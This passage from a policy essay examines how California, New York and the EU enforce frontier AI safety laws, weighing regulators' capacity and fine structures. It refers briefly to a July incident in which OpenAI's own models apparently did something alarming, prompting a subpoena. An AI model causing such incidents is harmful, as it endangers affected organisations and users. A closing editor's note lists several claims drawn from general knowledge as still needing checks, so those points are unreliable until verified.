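The attorney general's office needs technical expertise to understand the answers to its subpoenas. Bonta said in 2025 that his office would hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", according to Jenner & Block's *California Continues To Lead On AI With New Legislation And Enforcement Steps* (2025). He later told Reuters that it was building up its expertise through an AI oversight and accountability programme, as reported in Mediafax's *California înființează un departament de supraveghere a inteligenței artificiale*. The office brought a complex case within seven weeks of its subpoena, which suggests that it has some ability to handle such cases. But it had unusual help, because OpenAI had already published a detailed technical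 report on the attack and commissioned an independent one.

Without such reports, it would be harder to judge whether a developer ran the tests in its framework. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a study by Scott Singer, Marta Ziosi and colleagues for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes SB 53 as a bargain in which the state trusts companies to design their own safety practices and government bodies check the results. It concludes that California will need more people and organisations able to evaluate models, and will need to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

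The study came out in November, ten months after SB 53 took effect, and still treats basic matters as California's to decide, including how detailed frameworks should be and how officials should sort incident reports. A developer can hardly calculate its chance of being fined for a vague framework until the state decides how much detail it expects.

The study's list of contributors also suggests that few experts are available. Since working on it, one writer has moved to the California Office of Emergency Services, another to Anthropic, and one adviser to OpenAI.

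New York is building more of its capacity before the law takes effect. It opened its registration portal on 10 November, and a week later the attorney general announced the AI enforcement unit. Chip Dispatch's *New York Opens AI Safety Registration Portal* (2026) reports that a new research centre at Binghamton University, with $55 million in donations and capital funding, will test advanced models independently and help DIGIT, the office that receives the filings, review developers' frameworks.

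Developers in New York will also have to file summaries of the risks from internal use within 30 days of the end of each quarter, according to current guidance described by the National Law Review. The deadline should make a missing filing easy to notice, but it won't help detect a false one unless DIGIT or the research centre can check the contents.

None of this is enforcement yet. New York can't fine anyone under the act before January 2027, and Illinois's law also starts that year. If New York's attorney general brings an early case, the paper-mill study suggests that other developers will watch it closely.

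### The first four months of fines in the EU

The European Commission gained the power to fine providers of general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. It doesn't appear to have announced a fine by early December, and it is unclear whether it has sent any provider a formal request for information.

The absence of a fine is weak evidence of how strict the Commission will be, because large cases can take years. The Commission opened its Android case against Google in April 2015 and imposed the fine in July 2018. For models that were on the EU market before August 2025, providers also have until August 2027 to comply.

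Companies started responding to the EU AI Act before regulators could fine them. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed a voluntary code of practice that sets out how providers can meet the Act's requirements, while Meta refused to sign. All four expected to face the same maximum fine of 3% of turnover a year later, so the penalty base cannot explain why Meta chose differently.

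### Why compliance so far doesn't favour any penalty base

If every large developer published a complete framework in New York in January 2027, that wouldn't show that a $1 million maximum fine was enough, though supporters of flat fines could say it did. The leading developers were already publishing frameworks when the maximum was zero, so the result would look the same if the fine had no effect. A framework is also the easiest document to check, and publishing one doesn't show whether a developer reports incidents or carries out its tests.

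The same companies also fall under several laws. A developer that improves its framework in 2027 might be worried about flat fines in three states, an EU fine set as a share of its turnover, or a federal bill that would impose daily fines. It might write one document to satisfy all of them, and nobody outside the company could tell which law had prompted a particular paragraph.

OpenAI also faces lawsuits under older laws, so if it becomes more cautious, the fines in frontier AI laws may have little to do with the change. In June, Florida sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman, under the state's consumer protection law, among other claims, and asked for up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). The Associated Press reported that by November at least eight states were suing OpenAI over harm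 to ChatGPT users.

The events after the July attack illustrate this problem. On 1 October, the day after the subpoena, OpenAI said it had strengthened safeguards across its research systems, notified affected organisations and published its findings, according to CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models*. The state didn't sue until six weeks later. OpenAI's public statement would have been much the same whether it acted because it expected a lawsuit, because customers were alarmed, or because its managers were frightened by what their own models had done.

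The state laws may eventually allow one useful comparison, because developers on both sides of the $500 million revenue threshold must report critical safety incidents, but only those above it can be fined for failing to. If the smaller developers reported far fewer incidents per model released, that would be some evidence that the fine matters. But larger developers also have bigger safety teams and more users who notice problems, and there may be only a handful of companies on each side of the threshold. The comparison would also depend on reports that the states keep confidential.

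<!-- Editor's note, not for print: these items come from general knowledge, not from this section's pages, and need checking: both Karpoff studies; Gneezy and Rustichini; Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg; Ford and colleagues (sample size also missing); the finding on combined measures in Schell-Busey; the dates of the early safety frameworks and the Seoul commitments; Anthropic's Frontier Compliance Framework; the January 2027 date for California's incident summary; the EU code's signatories, the August 2027 transition date and the Android case dates. The statements that no fine has been announced under SB 53 or Article 101, and no case over GPT-5.3-Codex, rest on the absence of any report and need a fresh search. The Carnegie study's chapters on compliance and enforcement capacity, and the text of California's complaint, should be consulted before publication. -->
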